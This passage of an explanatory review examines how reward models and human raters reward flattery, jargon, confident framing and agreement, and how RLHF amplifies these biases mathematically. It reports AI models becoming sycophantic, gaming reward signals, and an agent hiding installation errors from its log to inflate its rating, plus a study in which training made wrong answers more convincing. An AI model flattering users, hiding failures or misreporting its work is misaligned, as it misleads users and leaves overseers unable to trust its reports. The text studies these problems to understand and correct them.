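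Reward scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the typical output of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This part of the study was observational, so it could not rule out that models whose style is associated with high scores may write better answers.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Fein and colleagues could compare scores with known answers. Most chatbot conversations have no known answer, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing two rewrites kept the side effects of rewriting from favouring either version. For each feature, three people judged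 each of 100 pairs.

The models disagreed with the majority of the three people in 39.4 percent of cases, which is poor agreement given that guessing would produce disagreement about half the time. The four reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. Their preferences also rose with the strength of the exaggerated features (a mean correlation of 0.36), while people's preferences fell slightly (−0.12).

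The reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. Jargon in natural answers may accompany real expertise, and a reward model can detect jargon even if it can't assess expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon without improving the answer, people did not favour the version with jargon, but the reward models still scored it higher. Raters had preferred list formatting more clearly in the training data (65.5 percent), and in the new pairs both people and reward models favoured it.

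These pairs differ in more than framing. In one example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer says that it "helps with weight" and "supports health". The vague answer contains less information, so a model that prefers it is failing to reward information, which is a more serious fault than favoring a style. The majority opinion of three people is also a doubtful standard, because confident wording can influence people's judgments, and a model's preference could be correct even when it differs from theirs.

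The flattery pairs used questions in which the user expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that the reward models mirror human tendencies here, but the models and people disagreed on 40.6 percent of the pairs.

Three general-purpose models used as automated judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of them current) chose the flattering answer much more often, about 75 to 85 percent of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these judges would therefore have rewarded flattery more.

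### The same argument in a different format

The format in which a judge sees an argument can matter as much as the argument's wording. Language models often give in when a user disputes their answer, but they do fairly well at comparing two answers side by side. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the format explains this difference. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and found pairs of answers that disagreed. Each model then received a rival answer, either as an objection from the user in a second message or next to its own answer in a single prompt.

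The models adopted the rival answer more often when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often when it included reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. This fits JUPE's result that supporting text sways judges. A casual objection such as "The answer should be C" swayed the models more than a formal critique did, although it gave little or no justification.

Models are sometimes right to change their answers. In about half of the pairs, the models' original answer was wrong and the rival answer was correct. Kim and Khashabi therefore measure the two situations separately. Only the rate at which a model abandons correct answers shows harm. This rate corresponds to a false positive rate.

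The comparison of casual and formal objections does not isolate tone, because only the formal versions included an instruction to take the model's "prior analysis into account" before choosing. That reminder could have made the models stick to their original answers regardless of tone. To isolate tone, an experimenter would have to put the reminder in both versions or in neither.

Format also affected the size of the effect in JUPE. With the answer and explanation in separate fields, a supporting explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Cai and colleagues merged the two into one response, the increase was 0.20 to 0.23. Correct answers gained more too, so the merged format may only have shifted the criterion further. Chatbots usually give answers and explanations together, so the rejection rates in JUPE's main test may understate how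 far explanations sway judges in ordinary use.

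## What large sets of human preferences show

In controlled experiments on framing, researchers build pairs of answers that differ in one way. Developers mostly train reward models on ordinary pairs, whose answers differ in accuracy, detail, length and tone at once. A large effect in an experiment could matter little in ordinary pairs if most choices depend on something else. To see whether it does, researchers score the answers in large sets of comparisons for many features and test which ones predict people's choices.

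### Agreement as a predictor of choice

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. For each pair, GPT-4 decided which answer had more of each of 23 features, including truthfulness, persuasiveness, authority and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression,

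P(A is chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of one feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices held out from its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 points, enough to turn an even choice into roughly 56 to 44 at most. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The researchers had combined explicit and implicit agreement into one effect, which gave agreement some advantage over features counted separately.

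In some versions of the analysis, authority predicted choices better than agreement did. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative answers as confident or forceful and possibly lacking nuance, so this result resembles the effect of assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues found. But GPT-4 judged truthfulness without verified answers to check against, so a confident tone may have helped answers seem truthful to it.

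### A convincing error against a correction

Sharma and colleagues compared agreement with correctness more directly by collecting 266 misconceptions, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed convincingly with the user. They chose the agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using a reward model, so it was about as appealing as they could make it.

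Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. That comparison is weak evidence about framing, because the bare correction gave no reasons. The reward model usually scored the full correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each full correction with the agreeing answer. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

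The difficulty scale makes the last result hard to interpret. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, and they concede that a few may be true. Any true statements would tend to fall in the hardest group, where a rater would be right to prefer the answer that agrees with them. That group includes the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", which is at least partly a matter of opinion.

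The researchers also had Claude 2's reward model choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model they had told to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the chosen answers still endorsed the error. With a perfect selector, which chose a truthful answer whenever there was one, the figure was about 25 percent. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model ranked a false one higher.

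### When agreement is deserved

Users are often right, so a preference for agreeable answers isn't necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three data sets. These were HH-RLHF, data from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers. Chatbot Arena is the earlier name of the site where a visitor voted for the wrong answer about cake pans.

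A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The net margin is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Data set | Net margin (points) | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Comparisons |
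|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. Three of the paper's authors had helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the lowest rate.

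Some of this preference is for models that don't dispute true claims. Chosen answers were slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain undeserved agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to contain undeserved objections, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. The second difference is larger in every set, and a developer would want to reward models for avoiding undeserved objections.

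The margin also varied with the kind of claim the user had made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the margin was larger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, it was larger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, at 23.4 points. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so someone who has just described a quarrel with a landlord may well prefer the answer that takes their side. But when Arena users made an invalid claim and seemed open to correction, they slightly favored the less agreeable answers (a margin of −3.5 points).

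Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each of these groups contains more than 100 comparisons. If the group with the 23.4-point margin has close to 100, the margin of error is about 13 to 15 points either way. That group's margin would still be positive, but it might not differ from the margins for other kinds of claim.

### How the validity labels were made and checked

The 23.4-point figure also depends on what counts as "invalid". The grading model gave each of the user's claims one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then classified how the answer responded to the claim, and fixed rules combined the two judgments. For example, the rules flagged an answer for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

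Conversations often contained several claims (2.5 on average in Chatbot Arena), and the researchers sorted each conversation by the worst label any of its claims received. A conversation could also count as both factual and moral, so the invalid claim in an "invalid, moral" conversation may have been a passing factual error, while the moral claim was reasonable.

To check the grader, three of the authors judged 299 prompts with answers, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of them. In the other 24 cases, it flagged an answer that most of the authors considered acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. On 99 further examples, it matched the agreed verdict of five experienced annotators 92 times.

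These checks tested the flag but did not test the validity labels separately. A grader can reach the right flag from the wrong label, for instance by labeling an unsupported claim invalid, and that error would put the conversation in the wrong row of the table.

The researchers also had two other models grade many of the same pairs. Agreement on which answer was more agreeable was only fair to moderate (kappas of 0.29 to 0.41), but all three graders found a positive net margin in every data set. The direction of the overall result is therefore fairly secure, though the breakdown by type of claim comes from one grader. It also isn't known what a model would learn from these choices, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues used automated judges in their training experiment.

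### Separating style from the strength of the model

The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models. If stronger models are also more agreeable, people will choose agreeable answers more often even if they care only about accuracy. A regression can control for this by estimating each model's strength.

The site's rankings already rely on such a regression, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a strength s, such that the probability of A's answer winning is σ(s_A − s_B). Style control, which the site's team introduced in August 2024, adds visible differences between the two answers:

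P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + γ₄x₄).

The four x's are the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text, each relative to the total for the pair. For example, if one answer has 600 words and the other 200, the x for length is 400/800, or 0.5. The regression estimates the weights γ and the strengths s together from all the votes. The ranking uses only s, which represents how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

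Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its contests with a rival, a log-odds of 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.25 of this, the remaining 0.16 implies that it would win only about 54 percent if both wrote answers of equal length. In the original analysis, length had by far the largest weight of the four features. The site made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025.

Those four features cover length and layout but not rhetorical moves such as sounding certain or praising the visitor, so a model keeps any votes it wins that way under style control. The correction can also go too far when a model's answers are longer because they explain more, since it then removes some of the votes the model won for explaining more.

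### Substance, flattery and length

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* uses the same kind of regression for the opposite purpose, holding model strength constant to estimate what the features of an answer contribute to people's votes. Prolific sells access to people who take part in studies and rate model answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are valuable. In its HUMAINE project, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and then chose a winner. The run through June 2026 covers 51 models, and the analysis of features uses 49,383 votes.

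Prolific first counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1. Most votes appear to belong to neither group. Elsewhere, Prolific reports that "surface" decided between 6.6 and 9 percent of contests, and if those are the cheap wins, the two kinds together make up less than a third of all votes.

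The regression uses all the votes. Each odds ratio in the table is for a one-standard-deviation advantage in the feature. The last column gives the second ratio as a share of wins between otherwise equal answers.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, model strength held constant | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
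| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

About 60 percent of the pooled effect of sycophancy disappears when model strength is held constant. Some of the stronger models also flattered more, and some of the weaker ones flattered less, so the pooled figure mixes people's preference for stronger models with the effect of flattery itself.

Prolific explains the difference by saying that weak models happen to be sycophantic, but that would make the pooled ratio smaller, not larger. The ratio of 1.12 doesn't depend on this explanation.

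The result for length differs from the Arena's, where longer answers did better. Recent models may already write so much that more text adds little. HUMAINE participants praised some models for being thorough but criticised the same models for "walls of text".

Answers whose confidence better matched the evidence did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.91), which fits the finding that raters overlook errors in assertive answers. More engaging answers did better (odds ratio 1.31), by at least as much as more substantive ones. Prolific counts engagement as part of good taste because it adds to an answer's appeal independently of substance, but its figures show that sycophancy does too. Whether people in HUMAINE mostly rewarded quality therefore depends partly on whether engagement counts as quality.

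Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, received top scores for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. Prolific suggests they come across as careful and clinical. Speed may also have mattered, since some participants complained about slow models.

Language models scored the features, and HUMAINE has no verified answers to check the scores against. This matters most for substance, because Cai and colleagues found that automated judges accept more wrong answers when those answers come with a supporting explanation. If the judges in HUMAINE did the same, Prolific credited some wins to substance that were due to a convincing argument, and the ratio of 2.49 to 1 is too high. Other researchers can't easily check this, because Prolific doesn't release the conversations.

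Asking participants to also compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust didn't solve the problem either, because a single factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation across all five ratings. People seem to have formed one overall impression that influenced their other ratings.

### Persuasiveness as a measured feature

Few analyses of preference data measure persuasiveness itself. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) included it among nine features of style, using two data sets from Chatbot Arena and a third called MultiPref. To keep content roughly constant, the researchers selected pairs of answers with similar meanings, measured by a program that represents each text as a list of numbers. Such a program would probably rate "your chance of having the disease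 is 99%" and "your chance of having the disease is 9%" as very similar, so the selection controls for topic much better than for correctness.

In MultiPref, greater persuasiveness went with 17.9 percent higher odds of being chosen, enough to turn an even choice into 54 to 46. In the two Arena sets, it had no significant effect. Both results are weak evidence. The MultiPref result may be due to chance, because the researchers ran 27 tests (nine features in three data sets) at the 5 percent level, where one or two would come out significant by chance. The Arena sets offered little chance of finding an effect, because GPT-4o-mini gave most answers there the lowest persuasiveness rating (the averages were 1.12 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 3).

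More authoritative answers did slightly worse in MultiPref, unlike in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. Chevi and colleagues measured authoritativeness with a classifier trained to detect expressions of uncertainty, whereas Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers' overall manner.

The most consistent predictor in the Arena sets was "richness", which raised the odds by 68 percent in one and 89 percent in the other. The researchers measured it by counting nouns, adjectives and conjunctions. A longer answer contains more of all three and often more information, so this result could reflect length, substance or both.

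### An unmeasured difference in quality

All these regressions can mistake a difference in quality for an effect of style. Suppose that raters don't care about tone at all. They judge 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and choose the correct one 75 percent of the time. One answer in each pair sounds confident and the other hedges. The confident answer is correct in 600 of the pairs, because the models are right somewhat more often when they sound sure. The number of wins for the confident answer is then

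600 × 0.75 + 400 × 0.25 = 550.

A regression on tone alone would give confidence an odds ratio of 550/450, or about 1.22, although tone influenced nobody. Adding a perfect measure of correctness would remove the effect. Adding the verdicts of an automated judge that was right 80 percent of the time would lower the odds ratio only to about 1.15, which is still larger than HUMAINE's 1.12 for sycophancy.

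This objection applies less to sycophancy in HUMAINE. Sycophancy's correlation with the substance score was only 0.04, and controlling for substance left its effect unchanged. But the flattering answers may have been better in ways the score didn't measure, such as being kinder to someone who was upset.

Controlling for apparent quality can also hide an effect of framing. If a confident tone makes GPT-4 more likely to label an answer truthful, a regression that includes truthfulness will attribute some of tone's influence to truthfulness.

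Sharma and colleagues tested whether their results depended on any single measured feature by leaving out one feature at a time. The weights changed somewhat, but the overall pattern held. The test can't rule out the influence of an important feature they didn't measure.

Such features may well exist. Prolific could predict only about 66 percent of its participants' choices with any method it tried. It then showed a language model which answers people had chosen and asked it why. The model gave plausible reasons, such as that an answer committed to a recommendation or cited named sources. Prolific scored the answers for these features without revealing which had won, but adding the scores made its predictions 1.4 points worse.

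## How training can enlarge a small rating bias

In HUMAINE, an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than an otherwise equal one got only about 53 percent of the wins. Training can enlarge this bias, which a developer could otherwise ignore. In the standard mathematical description of preference training, a policy trained on such votes could end up using the flattering style 76 or 91 percent of the time, depending on how closely the developer keeps it to its starting point.

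### From preferences to rewards

The description starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to rank whole models and developers use to score single answers. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Here σ is the logistic function from the earlier regressions, so the difference between two rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer.

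To separate framing from substance, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w_s · s(x, y) + w_f · f(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, s measures the answer's substance and f measures its persuasive framing. The weights w_s and w_f are how much each affects the rating. Real ratings may not be a simple weighted sum, since a confident tone may count for more when the rater is unsure of the facts.

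To limit how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the initial model and look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_init).

The first term is the average reward of the answers that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those same answers of log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y and π_init(y|x) is the same probability for the initial model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best policy is

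π*(y|x) ∝ π_init(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one divides by Z(x), the sum of the right-hand side over all possible answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short proof. Rearranging the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and a divergence can't fall below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

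### A bias raised to the tenth power

For any two answers, the formula implies

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_init(A) / π_init(B)] · exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β).

Since the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, training multiplies the initial model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In their example, 80 percent of raters prefer one of two answers. If the initial model wrote both equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the preferred one 99.9999 percent of the time.

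The table applies the same calculation to HUMAINE's odds ratios for sycophancy and substance, assuming for illustration that their logarithms are reward gaps. Nobody has shown that a reward model trained on the HUMAINE votes would learn these gaps.

| Advantage of one standard deviation | Odds ratio in the votes | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
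| Framing (sycophancy) | 1.12 | 0.113 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Substance | 1.28 | 0.247 | 11.8 | 139 |

If the initial model wrote framed and plain answers equally often, a factor of 3.1 raises the share of framed answers to 76 percent, and a factor of 9.6 raises it to 91 percent. At β = 0.01, the factor for framing exceeds 80,000.

Even the first of these factors may be too small. The ratio of 1.12 is adjusted for the strength of the competing models, but a reward model is usually given only prompts and answers, so it might learn the pooled ratio of 1.33 instead. At β = 0.1, that ratio would give a factor of about 17.

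Best-of-N sampling can enlarge a bias even faster, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose half of a policy's answers use persuasive framing, all the answers are equally good, and the reward model always scores the framed ones slightly higher. The highest-scoring of four answers is then framed 94 percent of the time, no matter how small the difference in score is.

Amplification also improves models. If 60 percent of raters pick the correct answer and the rest pick the wrong one through inattention, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the correct answer about 98 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that giving the majority some extra weight helps for this reason. They note that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in HH-RLHF.

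Slocum and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the penalty term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces a similar loss of variety to reward maximisation itself, which the penalty counteracts. The second explanation fits the formula better, since a larger β makes the policy less extreme. Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that β controls both how varied the answers are and how close they stay to the initial model.

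### When substance wins, and when framing decides

Suppose the initial model writes four kinds of answer equally often: good framed, good plain, poor framed and poor plain, where good and poor refer to substance. With the reward gaps in the table and β = 0.1, the trained policy writes 70 percent good framed answers, 22 percent good plain ones, 6 percent poor framed ones and 2 percent poor plain ones. The share of good answers rises from 50 to 92 percent. A good plain answer is 3.8 times as likely as a poor framed one, and about 14 times as likely at β = 0.05. As long as raters can see the difference in substance and it earns a larger reward than framing does, training harder, with a lower β, makes both persuasive framing and good substance more common.

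However, the odds ratios are for one standard deviation, and it may be much easier to train a policy to add flattery than knowledge. With these weights, an advantage of about 2.2 standard deviations in framing offsets a disadvantage of one in substance. The initial model can praise the user on any question, but it may almost never answer a hard one correctly, so training can rarely reinforce correct answers to hard questions, even if the reward for them is large.

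If two answers are equally good, framing alone decides between them. Such ties may be getting more common. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface features has slowly risen, and attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance. Even if these votes reward flattery, Prolific has not found that newer models are more sycophantic. The correlation between a model's order of arrival and its sycophancy is only about 0.01.

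Framing also determines which answer earns more reward when raters can't see a real difference in substance. If they notice the worse answer in only some comparisons, the reward gap for substance shrinks roughly in proportion. When they notice it in fewer than about 46 percent, that gap is smaller than the gap for framing, so a poor answer with persuasive framing earns more than a good plain one. Harder training then makes the problem worse. Detection rates this low are plausible, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported factual errors in assertive answers only about an eleventh as often as the researchers did.

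### Framing that accompanies good answers

Framing can also spread when raters don't reward it at all. Let λ stand for 1/β, the strength of optimisation. The average amount of framing in the best policy's answers to a given prompt is

E_λ[f] = Σ π_init · f · e^(λr) / Σ π_init · e^(λr),

where both sums run over all possible answers. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

dE_λ[f]/dλ = E_λ[f · r] − E_λ[f] · E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(f, r).

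Average framing therefore grows at a rate equal to its covariance with reward among the answers that the policy currently writes. Putting in the weighted sum for r splits this into two parts,

Cov(f, r) = w_f · Var(f) + w_s · Cov(f, s).

The first part is the direct reward for framing. The second is positive whenever framing tends to accompany substance, even if w_f is zero.

For example, suppose that 500 of every 1,000 initial answers are correct, and that 300 of the correct answers and 200 of the wrong ones sound confident. Suppose also that raters reward only correctness, with the gap of 0.247 from the table. Training at β = 0.1 then raises the share of correct answers to 92 percent and the share of confident ones from 50 to 58 percent. However hard the developer trains, the share of confident answers cannot pass 60 percent, because only 60 percent of correct answers sound confident. A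 direct reward for confidence could push it higher. A moderate rise in confident answers after training is therefore not enough to show that raters are biased towards them.

In HUMAINE, sycophancy was almost uncorrelated with substance. With the weights above, the direct reward would therefore account for about 92 percent of sycophancy's initial growth.

A reward model that measures substance poorly will give some weight to any feature that tends to go with substance in the training data, which can turn the indirect effect into a direct one. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that traces reliance on irrelevant features to the same two sources, an average bias towards the feature and its correlation with real quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats the second as the normal case, in which several features each carry some information about quality. It also cites an earlier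 finding that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data. Length is only a rough stand-in for rhetoric, but the finding shows that a weak preference can grow in practice as well as in theory.

### Sycophancy as a test case

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the covariance result holds for any measurable behaviour. (Their β is the λ used here.) They apply it to prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compare answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. Under weak optimisation, endorsement becomes more common if endorsing answers have the higher average reward.

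Their formula for the size of the change also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the initial model's probability of endorsing the belief. This factor is 0.25 for a model that endorses the belief half the time and about 0.01 for one that endorses it 1 percent of the time. A model that almost always gives the right answer to begin with is therefore largely protected, at least while optimisation is weak.

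Shapira and colleagues then ask which rater preferences would give endorsing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones. This depends on the endorsing answer's average log-odds of winning across all pairs of an endorsing and a correcting answer, not on the share of pairs it wins. Suppose an endorsing answer has a 58 percent chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten but only a 2 percent chance in the tenth. It wins 52 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds is about −0.10, so the reward favours correction and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. In other cases, strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the effect, because a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards may come to dominate.

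To see how often real reward models score endorsement above correction, the researchers had a model write 64 answers of each kind for each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On the rest, the same amplification should make the model more truthful. With best-of-N sampling, sycophancy did rise with N on the first group of prompts and fall on the second.

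That check is only partly independent, because reward scores determined both how the researchers grouped the prompts and which answers they selected. Some such result was therefore likely. The check does show that a gap in average reward, measured on answers from a different model, predicts what happens among the highest-scoring answers. The researchers did not measure raters' preferences, so the check can't show that raters caused the gap. They also did not test their conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards.

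### Raters who see only part of the work

The weighted sum leaves out any substance the rater can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models what the rater believes about that hidden part. In its main example, an AI agent has to install software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater doesn't know whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

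Suppose a rater scores a failed installation at −5 and no attempt at 0, and thinks that when a log doesn't mention an installation, there is a one in five chance that the agent tried and failed. The rater then scores that log at −1. By hiding a failure, the agent raises its score from −5 to −1 without repairing the computer.

Let J be the average true value of what a policy does, and J_obs the average value that the rater would estimate from what they see. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

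J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Standard RLHF maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises both E⁺ and J_obs, so it looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it lowers both E⁻ and J, so the rater underestimates it less but its real value falls. In their second example, the agent prints a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation worked, because the rater would otherwise suspect that it had skipped the job.

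Their central theorem compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, because it has the higher J_obs and the lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

Neither definition requires intent to deceive, so both apply to wording too. A wrong answer that raters overestimate because it sounds certain is inflation. An answer with three paragraphs on how carefully it was prepared, when the user needed one line, may be overjustification. For written answers, the hidden part is whatever a rater would need to check them, such as a source text. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, even the reward model for one task was not given the passage the questions were about.

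A more suspicious rater doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Lang and colleagues' simulations, the rater believed a silent log had a 90 percent chance of concealing a failure. The agent stopped hiding errors, but it overjustified instead of finding the best policy. Giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases. In the fourth, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to determine what the rater valued.

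The rater in this theory doesn't know what policy they are judging. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because they would expect the right number of hidden failures. Raters of a model in training are far from knowing its policy exactly, because the policy changes as the model learns.

### What real training does differently

Both theories assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training has a limited budget, and if it stops early, the policy will change less than the formula implies. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer halves all the rewards but keeps β at 0.1, the factor for framing falls from 3.1 to about 1.8.

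Other departures from the formula can make the effect larger. The formula keeps the initial odds between answers with equal rewards, but *ARMOR* (2026) describes how a policy can collapse onto a few "shortcut" kinds of answer with little penalty if the initial model already wrote them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts similar narrowing when β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal policy. A stock phrase of reassurance could come to dominate answers in this way even if many other wordings earned the same reward.

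The reward model also has to score answers unlike any in its training data, a problem that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls distribution shift. The weighted sum implies that twice as much flattery always adds twice the bonus. Human raters may soon tire of added flattery, but a reward model trained only on mild examples can't learn where they would stop rewarding it. The reward model can also exaggerate the raters' bias before the policy changes. People chose the answer with lists in 65.5 percent of the relevant training pairs, but the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time. The test pairs exaggerated the formatting, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

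Raters also differ from one another, but *BA-DPO* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats them all as if they shared one underlying reward. If half of the raters like flattery and half dislike it equally, a single reward may show no bias even though no rater is indifferent to it.

More comparisons would reduce some of these errors but not a bias that most raters share, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes one such bias, a preference for text to which a language model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

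## Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing? A disputed experiment

In theory, training favours well-argued wrong answers over plain correct ones if raters miss the errors too often. Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Training did not make their models more accurate, but the evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers. Three other researchers later examined the code and argued that the set-up made correct answers almost impossible to learn, which would make the result a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

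### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a data set of questions about long texts, mostly stories, that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult exercises with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

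The starting models, Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder, had about 7 billion parameters each. After some training on example answers, the researchers optimised them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, against one of three rewards:

- The task-specific reward, for reading questions, came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of argued answers to QuALITY questions.
- The general reward, also for reading questions, came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
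- The test-based reward, for programming, was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise.

The test-based reward replaced human ratings because there were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' later verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Because this training used no human ratings, it is analogous to RLHF but not an instance of it.

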